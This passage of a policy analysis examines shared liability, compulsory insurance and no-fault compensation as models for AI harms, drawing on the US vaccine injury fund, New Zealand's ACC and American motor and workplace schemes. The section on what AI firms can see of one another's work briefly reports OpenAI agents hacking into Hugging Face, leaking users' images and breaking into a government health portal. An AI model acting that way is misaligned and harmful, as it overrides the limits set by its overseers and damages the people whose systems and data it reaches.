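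For AI, Trout sees the most promise in insuring catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. He proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, preferably from a mutual they own together. He thinks a broad requirement with limits of about $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would wait to see what claims came in and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. From conversations with insurers, he expects a few hundred million dollars of cover to cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and the market to fail at limits well above $500 million. Even $2 billion would be only 0.2% of a $1 trillion loss, so an insurer with that limit would stand to lose far less than the public.

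Trout expects insurers to add less to safety where accidents that harm customers are small and frequent, such as those caused by faulty advice, because firms can win more business by selling safer products. That argument is weaker for the pharmacy's chatbot because patients can rarely judge how safe its answers are. Trout accepts that firms tend to take less care when customers cannot see a product's risks.

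### What AI firms can see of one another's work

AI developers' rivals see much less than INPO's inspectors do. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) find in *Catastrophic Liability* that many developers disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to verify their claims. Failures may also take time to come out. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also leaked 53 users' images and broken into a non-public part of an Australian government health portal. Under shared liability, OpenAI's rivals would have been financially exposed to failures they did not know about.

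Leading developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Trout sees it as a possible beginning of an INPO for AI but thinks it has a very long way to go.

Monitoring is easier to arrange within a supply chain. A developer that controls access to its model can require a fine-tuner's test results before granting access, and a deployer can ask for the same results before it buys. These are ordinary terms between a supplier and a customer. An open-weight developer, however, cannot withhold access from a fine-tuner that doesn't provide results.

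### Antitrust law and joint safety work

Rivals that agree on safety measures risk violating antitrust law. American courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering their benefits. They judge many other joint projects by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to sharing safety test results, but a pact to delay new models looks more like a limit on output.

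According to LawAI, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called within days of one another for slower development of the most advanced AI. On 18 September 2026, people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit concerns the pace of development, so a ruling might have little bearing on joint inspections or shared tests. But companies that fear being sued may avoid those too.

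People who favour joint safety work disagree about whether it needs special protection from antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work could go ahead without one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on this opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would plausibly survive the rule of reason, but would write an exemption into the law creating shared liability to remove any doubt. Trout suggests that compulsory insurance through a mutual could give developers a government-approved place to cooperate on safety.

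Exclusion is harder to protect than the exchange of information. If developers had to buy insurance from a mutual that their rivals controlled, those rivals could keep a newcomer out by refusing to cover it. Shared liability would give them a financial reason to do so even if the newcomer was careful. In the example with five developers, a failed company with only $1 billion would leave each of the other four to pay almost $75 billion instead of $50 billion, so they would gain more from excluding a poorer company than an equally safe richer one.

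## What the US vaccine injury fund did to manufacturers' incentives

Firms that share liability have a reason to prevent accidents only if accidents cost them something. The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program removed most of that cost for vaccine makers. It pays injured people from a tax on every dose, and the manufacturer pays the same tax whether its vaccine injures many people or none. The evidence is weak, but it doesn't clearly show that vaccines became less safe after the fund opened in 1988, even though the free-riding argument alone implies that they should have. This is probably because vaccine makers face strict controls unrelated to lawsuits.

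### The lawsuits behind the 1986 Act

In the early 1980s, American parents sued the makers of DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). They blamed the pertussis component for convulsions and other neurological illness. Vaccine lawsuits between 1980 and 1986 claimed $3.6 billion in damages, according to *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010).

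Lawsuits made DTP much more expensive than DT, a similar vaccine without the pertussis part. In 1975, a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents, in 2008 dollars. By 1986, DTP cost $14.58 more than DT, and Philipson and colleagues attribute almost all of DTP's price to liability. Little of this money reached patients. An earlier study they cite estimated that firms spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar of compensation.

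In *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985), the legal scholar Edmund Kitch called the effects of liability law on vaccines "disastrous". Dorit Reiss recounts in CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation* that manufacturers were leaving the market and that most people who sued them lost. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 was a compromise that protected manufacturers from lawsuits and gave injured people an easier way to claim compensation.

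### How the fund pays

The tax is 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, so a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25. An injured person has to file a petition against the government before suing a manufacturer. Officials called special masters decide the petitions in the US Court of Federal Claims. The petitioner has to show that the vaccine caused the injury, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless.

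The official Vaccine Injury Table makes this easier for some injuries. If a listed injury begins within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. The table lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings, and pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering or for a death. It usually pays the petitioner's lawyers even if the claim fails.

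HRSA, the federal agency that runs the fund, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that people had filed about 30,100 petitions by 1 August 2026. Of these, 13,310 had led to compensation and the court had dismissed 13,360. The fund had spent $5.7 billion, including lawyers' fees. Among petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, 11,050 led to compensation, while manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses. HRSA describes this as about one award per million doses, but its figures work out at almost two. Neither number measures the rate of injury, because most awards are settlements that leave the cause undecided.

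The fund's legal costs are far lower than those of the earlier lawsuits, though they have risen. Over its lifetime, the fund has paid lawyers 13 cents for every dollar it paid petitioners. In the 2025 fiscal year, it paid lawyers 45 cents per dollar. These figures exclude the government's own costs. A decision takes two to three years on average.

### Who can still sue a manufacturer

A petitioner who rejects the court's decision can sue the manufacturer, but the Act rules out several kinds of claim. Before 1986, courts had begun to hold manufacturers liable for failing to adopt a safer design. Some even held them liable for not developing a safer vaccine that regulators had never approved, according to *Vaccine Liability in the Light of Covid-19*. That rule gives manufacturers a strong reason to look for improvements, but also exposes them to claims about products that do not yet exist.

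In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held by six votes to two that the Act bars all claims that a vaccine's design was defective. The parents of a girl who had seizures after a DTP vaccination had lost in the vaccine court and then sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have sold a safer design. The dissenting justices objected that nobody would then make manufacturers keep up with scientific advances.

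Apolinsky and Van Detta (2010), in *Rethinking Liability for Vaccine Injury*, described the fund's protection as "virtual immunity". That is a little too strong, since people can still sue over manufacturing errors, such as a contaminated batch. The protection also doesn't cover injuries to volunteers in vaccine trials, according to *Policy strategies for inclusion of pregnant and lactating women in vaccine research*. A manufacturer therefore still has a legal reason to make each dose correctly, but a much weaker one to improve the design.

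Two recent bills would change the fund in opposite ways. One, a bipartisan House bill, would add special masters to reduce the backlog, raise the $250,000 limits and give people five years to claim instead of three. It would also add COVID-19 vaccines, which the fund still doesn't cover, according to CBS News' *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation court*. Claims about them go to a separate emergency programme that protects manufacturers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. By June 2026, that programme had decided 8,004 claims and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

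The other bill, Senator Rand Paul's End the Vaccine Carveout Act, would let injured people sue manufacturers without going through the fund. Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine* (2026) argues that this would repeat the experience of the 1980s and cause the country to lose more vaccines.

### A tax that doesn't reward a safer vaccine

Suppose a vaccine injures two people per million doses and each injury costs $500,000, so the expected loss is $1 per dose. An extra purification step costing 30 cents per dose would halve the risk, preventing 50 cents of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, the step would reduce the manufacturer's total cost from $1 to 80 cents per dose. Under the fund, the manufacturer pays a 75-cent tax whether or not it adds the step, so its marginal liability is zero and the step raises its total cost to $1.05.

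Until 1998, the tax varied with risk. Congress set it at the estimated cost of liability for each type of vaccine, $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 6 cents for a dose of DT. This gave buyers a reason to prefer less risky types, but a manufacturer that made its DTP safer still paid $4.56 a dose.

Resetting the tax regularly to match claims would have helped only a little if several companies made the same type of vaccine. In the example, a manufacturer with a quarter of the market that added the purification step would lower the average loss, and so the tax, by 12.5 cents per dose. Its competitors would get the same tax cut, and it would still be 17.5 cents per dose worse off. Only a manufacturer with the whole market would get the full tax cut of 50 cents per dose. AI firms with equal strict shares face the same free-riding problem.

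The Heritage Foundation (2025) argues that the Act "removed the economic motivation for manufacturers to ensure product safety", but that follows only if liability was their sole economic motivation.

### What else keeps manufacturers careful

Before a company can sell a vaccine in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve it based on clinical trials. Philipson and colleagues show that liability may then add nothing to safety. Suppose the threat of lawsuits would lead a manufacturer to test 3,000 people, but the FDA requires 5,000. The manufacturer tests 5,000 with or without lawsuits, so removing liability lowers the price and leaves safety unchanged. If lawsuits would have led it to test 8,000, removing liability would reduce testing to 5,000.

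They think the FDA's requirements are usually the stricter of the two, partly because drug companies seldom run more trials than the FDA demands. That evidence concerns testing before approval, so it is less informative about improvements to already approved vaccines, where the loss of design claims matters most.

Safety monitoring continues after a vaccine is approved. The 1986 Act requires doctors and other providers to report certain health problems that follow vaccination, as *Prevention and Control of Seasonal Influenza with Vaccines* explains. These reports go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which also accepts reports from manufacturers, patients and others. If officials find a danger in the reports, they can stop recommending the vaccine, and the manufacturer loses most of its sales. For a successful product, that loss could easily exceed what injured people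 would have won in court.

RotaShield, which the FDA approved in 1998, was the first vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. Within about a year, reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction led officials to suspend its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* says it is unclear whether the prospect of lawsuits influenced the withdrawal. The fund had already limited that prospect. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each tested their vaccine on more than 60,000 infants before approval, so safety effort rose considerably without a return to ordinary liability. However, surveillance caught RotaShield's problem only after some infants had been harmed, and a better trial might have prevented that harm.

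The replacement of DTP is the other main counterexample. In the 1990s, American manufacturers switched to DTaP, which contains purified pieces of the pertussis bacterium instead of whole cells and causes fewer side effects, even though the fund already protected them from most claims about the older vaccine. But Japan had been using similar vaccines since 1981, and the lawsuits of the 1980s had given companies a reason to develop them. The switch therefore shows that a safer vaccine can replace an older one under a no-fault fund, but not that the fund encouraged anyone to invent it.

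### Two studies that disagree

Philipson and colleagues compared VAERS reports for five childhood vaccines introduced before the fund with those for eight they classed as newer. The older vaccines averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 children of the recommended age, and the newer ones averaged 9.3. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that the fund had not led to more dangerous vaccines.

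DeLong (2017), in *Is "Delitigation" Associated with a Change in Product Safety?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Using national and state data, she found significantly more adverse events for vaccines licensed after the Act than for those licensed before it. She then used a statistical method that separates the part of such a gap explained by measured differences between the groups from the rest, and attributed the gap to the change in the law.

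Both studies have the same basic weakness. A report to VAERS means that somebody noticed a health problem after a vaccination, not that the vaccine caused it. The number of reports also depends on how worried people are. In *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism*, Motta and Stecula use reports about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to measure how a retracted paper linking the vaccine to autism affected public concern.

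The two pertussis vaccines show how misleading the counts can be. In the figures from Philipson and colleagues, the older DTP has 4.4 reports per 100,000 children and the safer DTaP has 8.4. But the DTP rate seems to count every young child up to 2006, long after doctors had switched to DTaP. Counting only children from 1990 to 1995 would raise the DTP rate to about 12, making DTaP look safer.

Their comparison also includes a rotavirus vaccine from 2006 but leaves out RotaShield, the clearest case of a vaccine that proved too risky after the Act. With only 13 vaccines, the comparison could easily miss a real decline in safety. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the newer vaccines could have anywhere from 18 fewer to 6 more reports per 100,000 children than the older ones.

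DeLong's attribution of the result to the law is no more secure. Every vaccine licensed after 1986 is also newer, and many protect against different diseases or go to people of different ages. Manufacturers also had time to withdraw the worst of the older vaccines, so the ones still in use are not a representative sample. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these differences from the effect of liability unless the researcher has measured them all. A journal later retracted a different paper by DeLong, on the HPV vaccine and fertility (discussed on the blog Respectful Insolence, 2019), but that doesn't show whether this one is wrong.

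Neither study observed what manufacturers did, such as how much they spent on quality control or safer designs. In October 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., began a campaign to document vaccine injuries, and his department has proposed paying doctors for reports to VAERS. The number of reports would probably rise even if vaccine safety did not change, which may make future comparisons even harder.

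### Prices, supply and investment

The fund's effect on prices is much clearer. Between 1988 and 1995, the pre-tax price of DTP fell by 34% after inflation. The prices of measles and mumps vaccines, which had also carried high liability costs, fell by 31% and 22%. The prices of DT and the oral polio vaccine, which had attracted few lawsuits, stayed the same or rose, so the change in liability probably caused most of the fall.

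Investors also valued new vaccines more highly. DeLong (2018), in *Can ‘delitigation’ transform an industry?*, found that the stock market's average response to the licensing of a new vaccine increased after the Act, while its response to new drugs from companies that made no vaccines did not change.

The fund may have led companies to start more vaccine trials. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Amy Finkelstein studied three policies, including the fund, that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. Together, the policies were associated with 2.5 times as many new clinical trials of vaccines against those diseases. The other two policies directly increased demand for vaccines, so the fund's contribution may have been smaller.

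More investment can improve safety indirectly if some of the new vaccines are safer than the old ones, but it can also put more people at risk if they are not. Rising investment therefore isn't evidence that manufacturers took more care under the fund.

### Vaccine funds in other countries

Many countries have vaccine injury schemes, but few finance them as the United States does. *Comparing No-Fault Compensation Systems for Vaccine Injury* (Fairgrieve, Borghetti and colleagues, 2023) traces the early schemes to an idea in German law that the state should compensate people who make a sacrifice for the common good. In 1953, West Germany's highest civil court applied this idea to people injured by compulsory smallpox vaccination. France created a scheme in 1964, and Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the Scandinavian countries followed in the 1970s. The number of countries with schemes rose from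 25 in 2018 to 43 in 2021, mostly because of COVID-19.

Governments pay for most of these schemes from general taxation, so manufacturers' contributions, if they make any, do not depend on how safe their vaccines are. In Sweden and Finland, drug companies instead finance insurance that covers injuries from medicines, including vaccines.

Manufacturers' incentives depend more on whether they can be sued than on who funds the compensation. In Britain, a person who receives the government's fixed payment for severe disablement can still sue the manufacturer. In France, the national compensation office can take over the victim's claim and try to recover its payment from whoever was responsible. A manufacturer in either country could therefore have to pay for a defective vaccine if the claimant met the ordinary legal tests. These arrangements preserve some marginal liability without making the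 injured person wait for the outcome of a lawsuit.

Comparing injury rates between countries would reveal little about these differences. Large manufacturers sell the same vaccines in many countries, so one country's rule affects only part of their return on a safer design.

### Whether AI harms meet the same conditions

The vaccine fund could remove most liability for design without an obvious loss of safety because a regulator tests each vaccine before sale and can end its sales afterwards. Most AI products reach the public without a comparable test. A vaccine also stays the same from one dose to the next, whereas a developer can update the model behind the pharmacy's chatbot overnight. If the law replaced liability with a flat levy on conversations, the fine-tuner could skip its test and no regulator would stop it.

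Surveillance would also be weaker for AI harms than for vaccine injuries. Doctors know when they have vaccinated a child and have a legal duty to report certain problems, but a hospital that treats a stroke may never learn that the patient had consulted a chatbot.

An injury table would be possible for some AI harms. If interrupting blood thinners caused the whole increase in clotting that Doshi cites, it caused about 95% of the clots during such gaps. A fund could reasonably presume causation if a chatbot's records showed that it had told a patient to stop the drug and the patient had a stroke soon afterwards. An entry for bad financial advice or a leaked manuscript would be much harder to write because the harm has no typical form or timing.

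The cost of vaccine injuries is also fairly predictable. The fund spent about $207 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and no single vaccination can cause a loss that would bankrupt it. A $1 trillion loss from an AI catastrophe would equal almost 5,000 years of that spending.

Vaccines protect people who don't receive them, which gives the public a reason to accept some of the risk in return for lower prices and a steady supply. Most chatbots offer no such benefit to people who never use them, so making chatbots cheaper would mostly lead to more conversations, including some that do more harm than good.

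A narrow class of AI products could come closer to meeting these conditions. Chatbots that answer questions about medicines might qualify if a regulator tested each one before launch and after every change to the underlying model, and required pharmacies and hospitals to report suspected injuries. The tests would still have to be strict enough to replace the care that liability would otherwise encourage.

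## What accident rates show in New Zealand and under other no-fault schemes

A vaccine maker that no longer pays for injuries still needs a regulator's approval before it can sell anything. Drivers and employers are less tightly controlled, so no-fault schemes for roads and workplaces are a harder test of whether people take less care when they stop paying for accidents. The answer seems to depend on how a scheme changed the costs paid by whoever could have prevented the accident. Some studies find several percent more road deaths where a scheme removed part of drivers' liability. Workplace deaths appear to be lower where employers pay for more of the harm, but mainly when the employer controls the danger.

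### How New Zealand replaced lawsuits

On 1 April 1974, New Zealand replaced most lawsuits over accidental injury with a public fund. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which now runs the fund, pays for treatment and rehabilitation and replaces 80% of lost earnings after the first week. It covers accidents at work, on the road and at home, whoever was at fault. In return, nobody may sue for compensation for an injury the scheme covers.

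Careless firms still face some legal threats. An injured person can sue for exemplary damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. But in 2010 the Supreme Court limited these to defendants who intended harm or knowingly risked it, so a firm that merely overlooks a danger is unlikely to owe them. The state can also prosecute unsafe employers. The Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 set fines of up to $3 million (all sums for New Zealand are in its own dollars) for companies that recklessly endanger people, and bars them from insuring against those fines.

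The business ministry (MBIE) explains in its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024) that ACC keeps five separate accounts. The table gives the average levies for 2026/27 from MBIE's *Consultation on 2025/26* (2024).

| Account | Injuries it covers | Who pays | Average levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | At work | Employers and the self-employed | $0.69 per $100 of earnings |
| Earners' | Workers' injuries outside work, except on the road | Workers | $1.52 per $100 of earnings |
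| Motor Vehicle | On public roads | Vehicle owners | $131.94 per vehicle |
| Non-Earners' | People without paid work | Government | None |
| Treatment Injury | Caused by medical treatment | Government and levy payers | No separate levy |

These accounts mostly charge the group that suffers the injuries or takes part in the activity, which is not always the group that causes them. If an office worker falls from a faulty ladder at home, other workers' levies pay for her treatment and the ladder's maker pays nothing. A country that copied this for AI would charge the people who use chatbots, and the developer, fine-tuner and deployer would have no marginal liability.

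The motor levy depends on the type of vehicle, so an owner who causes a crash pays the same levy the following year. Motorcyclists are a partial exception because, from July 2026, riders who have completed an advanced safety course get a 25% discount. This rewards a precaution that ACC can check without waiting for a crash.

### How an employer's record changes its levy

In April 2011, ACC began using experience rating to adjust larger employers' work levies. An employer qualifies if it has paid at least $10,000 a year in levies for three years. Only about 13,000 of 655,000 levy payers qualified in 2023, but according to MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2021), such employers have around 40% of the workforce.

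The New Zealand Government's *Accident Compensation (Experience Rating) Regulations 2025* (2025) set out how ACC calculates an employer's discount or surcharge. For each of three past years, ACC compares the employer with its industry on two measures, both relative to payroll: days of lost-earnings compensation, and claims with treatment costs above $750. It multiplies each percentage difference by a weight that grows with payroll, because chance affects a small firm's record more. Days count for 75% of the result and claims for 25%. The most recent year counts most, and ACC rounds the final figure to the nearest 10%, up to a maximum discount of 50% or a maximum surcharge of 100%.

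Suppose an employer with a payroll of $11 million has an ordinary number of claims, but in one year its injured staff need twice the average number of days off. ACC gives that 100% excess a weight of 50%, and days count for 75%, which leaves 37.5%. When that year is the most recent of the three in the calculation, its share is 100/210, which reduces the 37.5% to about 18%, and ACC rounds this up to a 20% surcharge. At the average levy rate, including a 7.2% charge that all rated employers pay to fund the programme, the employer's levy is about $81,400, and the surcharge adds about $16,300. The surcharge falls to 10% for two more years as the bad year ages.

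The next table applies the same rules to employers of three sizes, each with one year of twice the usual days off.

| Payroll | Weight on the employer's own record | Levy before adjustment | Surcharge over three years | Total extra levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 33% | $22,200 | 10%, 10%, 0% | $4,400 |
| $11 million | 50% | $81,400 | 20%, 10%, 10% | $32,500 |
| $75 million | 100% | $554,800 | 40%, 20%, 10% | $388,300 |

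The strength of this incentive depends on what the days off cost. If the employer with the $11 million payroll had 200 extra days off among staff earning $70,000 a year, ACC would pay about $30,700 more in lost earnings, and the employer's levies would rise by slightly more than that. In the same industry, the smallest employer in the table would pay back only about half of what its extra days cost.

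Rounding makes the incentive uneven. If days off work at the $11 million employer had risen by a quarter instead of doubling, its levy would not have changed. The formula also stops counting a claim after 365 days, although ACC may support a badly injured worker for decades. The extra levy an employer pays for a severe injury can therefore be a small fraction of the harm.

Under a separate rule for deaths, one or more in the most recent year add 20 percentage points to the levy adjustment, so a second death that year adds nothing. In MBIE's 2021 figures, the average first-year cost of this rule was $3,274 for employers with levies up to $25,000 and about $396,000 for those paying over $1 million. A large employer would pay about 120 times as much as a small one for the same death.

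### Whether accidents rose after 1974

The end of injury lawsuits in New Zealand should have had little effect on how carefully people drove, because drivers already paid little of the cost of injuring others. Since 1928, the law had required vehicle owners to insure against injuring other people, at a premium that did not depend on their driving record. When a careless driver injured someone, the insurer paid the victim and the driver's own costs hardly changed. The no-fault scheme replaced this flat premium with another flat charge.

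Studies disagree about whether no-fault made roads less safe. Craig Brown's *Deterrence in Tort and No-Fault* (1985) found no sign that New Zealanders drove worse after no-fault began in 1974. Cohen and Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003) reports that McEwin's *No-Fault and Road Accidents* (1989) compared New Zealand with Australia and found that no-fault laws increased road deaths.

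The timing makes it hard to choose between them. The reform took effect nationwide on a single day, a few months after the 1973 oil crisis had raised petrol prices and led the government to cut the speed limit on open roads to 50 miles per hour. Road deaths fell in 1974, but they might have fallen further if injured people could still have sued. Comparing New Zealand with Australia helps only if the oil crisis and other changes affected both countries' roads in the same way.

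New Zealand is also a small country, with around 700 road deaths a year. Chance alone could move that total by about 50 in either direction, so even a 6% increase would be hard to detect in one year. Injury claims can't be counted instead, because after 1974 people could claim for injuries that nobody else had caused, so claims could rise without any change in the number of accidents.

### Whether experience rating made employers safer

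Experience rating began long after the lawsuits ended, so its effects can be assessed separately. A 2014 analysis by the consultancy Sapere found no statistically valid improvement in claims per employee. A 2015 evaluation by MBIE and ACC found only weak evidence of fewer claims, mostly among larger firms in riskier industries. ACC wrote in *No claims discount and experience rating subsidy* (2024) that the expected fall in injuries had not happened.

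The evaluators' interviews suggest this was because employers thought the discounts and surcharges too small to justify changing how they managed safety, and were influenced more by anticipated changes in the law. Research ACC gathered before the launch suggested that employers respond when insurance costs more than 1% or 2% of payroll and when an adjustment changes the premium by at least a quarter. The average work levy is 0.69% of payroll. In the example, the $11 million employer's first surcharge was 20% of its levy, or 0.15% of its payroll.

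Smaller firms had a simpler scheme, the No Claims Discount, which changed their levy by 10% at most. MBIE gives the example of a machine parts maker with a wage bill of $500,000 and a levy of $2,750, for which the discount was worth $275. The law already required the firm to pay an injured worker's first week of compensation, which for a full-time employee was at least $741, more than the firm would lose with its discount. About 93% of the firms in the scheme got the discount, and many of the others had probably been unlucky. ACC ended the scheme in April 2026.

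None of this proves that experience rating has no effect. The 2014 analysis covered only the first few years, when levies still partly reflected accidents from before the launch. A better test would compare employers just above the $10,000 threshold with those just below it, though experience rating gives employers of that size the weakest incentive. The largest employers can insure themselves, and the NZ Herald reported that 136 firms with about a fifth of the workforce did so when rating began. These firms bear more of the cost of their own accidents, but comparing them with other firms would be misleading if the safest firms chose to self-insure.

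### Road deaths under American no-fault insurance

The United States offers better comparisons for motoring because some states adopted no-fault insurance laws and others did not. Under these laws, a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries, and the injured person can sue whoever caused the crash only if the injury passes a threshold. By the mid-1970s, 16 states had such laws (Rabin 2005, *The Renaissance of Accident Law Plans Revisited*). Adoption then stalled, and several states later repealed their laws or let drivers choose between systems.

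Elisabeth Landes (1982), in *Insurance, Liability, and Accidents*, estimated that these laws had increased fatal accidents by a few percent where the limits on lawsuits were mild and by more than 10% where they were strict. Zador and Lund repeated her analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found the opposite. Other studies, including David Loughran's for RAND in 2001, found no significant effect.

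US states that adopt no-fault may differ from the others in ways that also affect road deaths. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) tried to correct for this in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, using data from all the states for 1968 to 1994. They estimated that fatality rates were 5.5% to 9.9% higher under no-fault than under ordinary liability, as Knowledge at Wharton reports.

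Cohen and Dehejia give another reason why studies disagree. States generally made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, and insurance alone can make drivers less careful, but earlier studies measured the two changes together. Using data from 1970 to 1998, Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance, excluding states that had added no-fault benefits without limiting lawsuits. They estimated that the limits on liability increased deaths by about 6%, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year across the whole country.

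The estimated increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they used only the four-year window around each state's change of law, though this left them with far fewer observations. They also estimate that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers leads to about 2% more deaths, but their direct estimates of compulsory insurance's effect on deaths changed sign between specifications. *On the road again* found that states that raised the minimum amount of cover between 1982 and 2006 tended to have higher death rates, which gives some support to the idea that insurance makes drivers less careful.

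No-fault laws also varied widely from state to state. Massachusetts at first let people sue once their medical costs passed $500, while New York replaced lawsuits for the first $50,000 of economic loss. Rabin thinks the Massachusetts law had a minimal effect on lawsuits. But Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, found that even modest thresholds halved the number of people who won compensation from another driver, and that the strictest may have cut it by nine tenths. A study that groups these states together averages over laws that removed very different amounts of liability.

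A more basic doubt is whether deaths are the right measure. No-fault laws mainly block lawsuits over minor injuries, and the family of someone who dies in a crash can usually still sue. The laws could still increase deaths if drivers who worry less about minor crashes take less care in general. But drivers also risk their own lives, so it would be a little surprising if the prospect of a lawsuit made them much more careful. A 5% to 10% increase in deaths is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to rule out no increase.

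### Workplace deaths when employers pay for injuries

Most American states introduced workers' compensation between 1911 and 1920. Before then, an injured worker had to prove the employer's negligence and could still lose if he had known of the danger or if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Under the new laws, employers paid limited benefits for nearly every injury at work, and workers gave up most of their right to sue. Employers therefore had to pay for many accidents that had cost them nothing before. No-fault motor insurance, by contrast, reduced what careless drivers could owe.

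*Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (Fishback, 1987) found that fatal accident rates in coal mines were higher after states introduced workers' compensation. Miners worked in separate underground rooms, and supervisors saw them only briefly each day. Mines paid them by the ton, so they lost income when they stopped to prop up the roof. With better compensation for injuries, some miners may have spent less time on such precautions, and closer supervision would have cost mine owners more than the accidents did. Chelius (1976) found that deaths from machinery fell after the same change in factories, where employers controlled the machines. The contrast fits Shavell's point that making a richer party liable reduces risk only to the extent that it can control whoever causes the harm.

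For more recent decades, Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, compared workplace death rates with the benefits each state required. They estimated that deaths would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Their comparison cannot fully exclude the effects of other differences between generous and less generous states. Still, deaths are a good measure because higher benefits give workers a reason to report more injuries but can hardly increase the reporting of deaths.

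Insurers tie large employers' premiums closely to their own claims, but charge small employers mostly by industry. Ruser (1985) found that higher benefits were associated with more reported injuries, but that this association was weaker in larger firms. Premiums tied to claims may explain the difference by giving large firms a reason to prevent injuries, although large firms also differ from small ones in many other ways.

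Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod (2007) found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and stronger evidence that inspections that result in penalties do. In its 2024 analysis, MBIE notes that doubts about experience rating are common in studies of other countries.

Some workplace illnesses, like some harms from AI supply chains, have several possible causes. A miner with black lung disease may have breathed coal dust at several mines, and nobody can tell which one made him ill. Under the federal scheme that Rabin describes, the last company to employ him for at least a year usually pays. If he worked for one company for 20 years and then another for two, the second company pays everything. If that company has defaulted or nobody can identify it, a fund financed by a tax on mine operators pays.

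This means the miner does not have to argue about causes, but it gives an operator less reason to control dust if its miners usually move on. The equivalent for AI would be to charge the deployer, and to use a levy on all firms to cover cases where the deployer cannot pay. The developer and the fine-tuner would then pay only the levy.

### Hidden claims

An employer can reduce its recorded injuries without making the work safer. When New Zealand introduced experience rating, unions and two opposition parties argued that employers would press workers to say that accidents had happened somewhere else. Kiwiblog's *Experience rating for ACC* (2011) called this a smear and argued that employers would not break the law for a small payment. That argument also counts against experience rating, because a payment too small to make an employer lie may also be too small to make it buy safer machines,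 which will often cost more than hiding a claim.

This kind of relabelling is unusually easy in New Zealand because the fund also covers accidents at home. A worker who agrees to say that he hurt his back in the garden still gets 80% of his earnings after the first week. His employer avoids paying the first week's compensation and keeps the injury off its record, and other workers' levies pay for the injury. In 2021, when the government considered raising the maximum surcharge from 75% to 100%, MBIE thought this might slightly increase the risk of suppressed and disputed claims.

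Employers can also reduce their levies by bringing injured staff back sooner, for example on lighter duties. This often helps the worker, but it does not prevent the injury. New Zealand's formula rewards early returns heavily, since days off count for three quarters of the result. If claims fall after a fund introduces rating, researchers need death records, hospital records or inspections to learn whether accidents also fell.

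AI firms would have similar opportunities. An experience-rated fund would give the deployer a reason to delete old conversations or dispute that they were connected to a patient's stroke, unless the fund could obtain the records itself.

### Flat and rated charges for AI firms

These studies support a link between what people are charged for accidents and how much care they take, but not a fixed effect of no-fault schemes on safety. American no-fault motor laws removed part of drivers' liability without replacing it with a charge as closely tied to their driving, and deaths may have risen. Workers' compensation increased what employers owed, and deaths seem to have fallen where employers controlled the hazards. New Zealand's experience rating shows that linking a levy to a firm's record may not improve safety if the sums are small compared with the firm's other costs.

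A flat charge might harm safety more in an AI supply chain than on the roads, because a careless driver can die in the crash, while a developer that skips a test is not the one injured. Employers also have reasons beyond their levies to prevent accidents, because they lose trained staff and may have to pay more to attract people to dangerous work. Workers can see many of the dangers they face, but patients who use a chatbot seldom can.

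However, AI firms may respond more readily than drivers or small employers to a charge based on their accident record. A large developer has staff who can work out how much money an extra test would save. In this respect it resembles the big industrial employers for which the evidence on experience rating is least discouraging.

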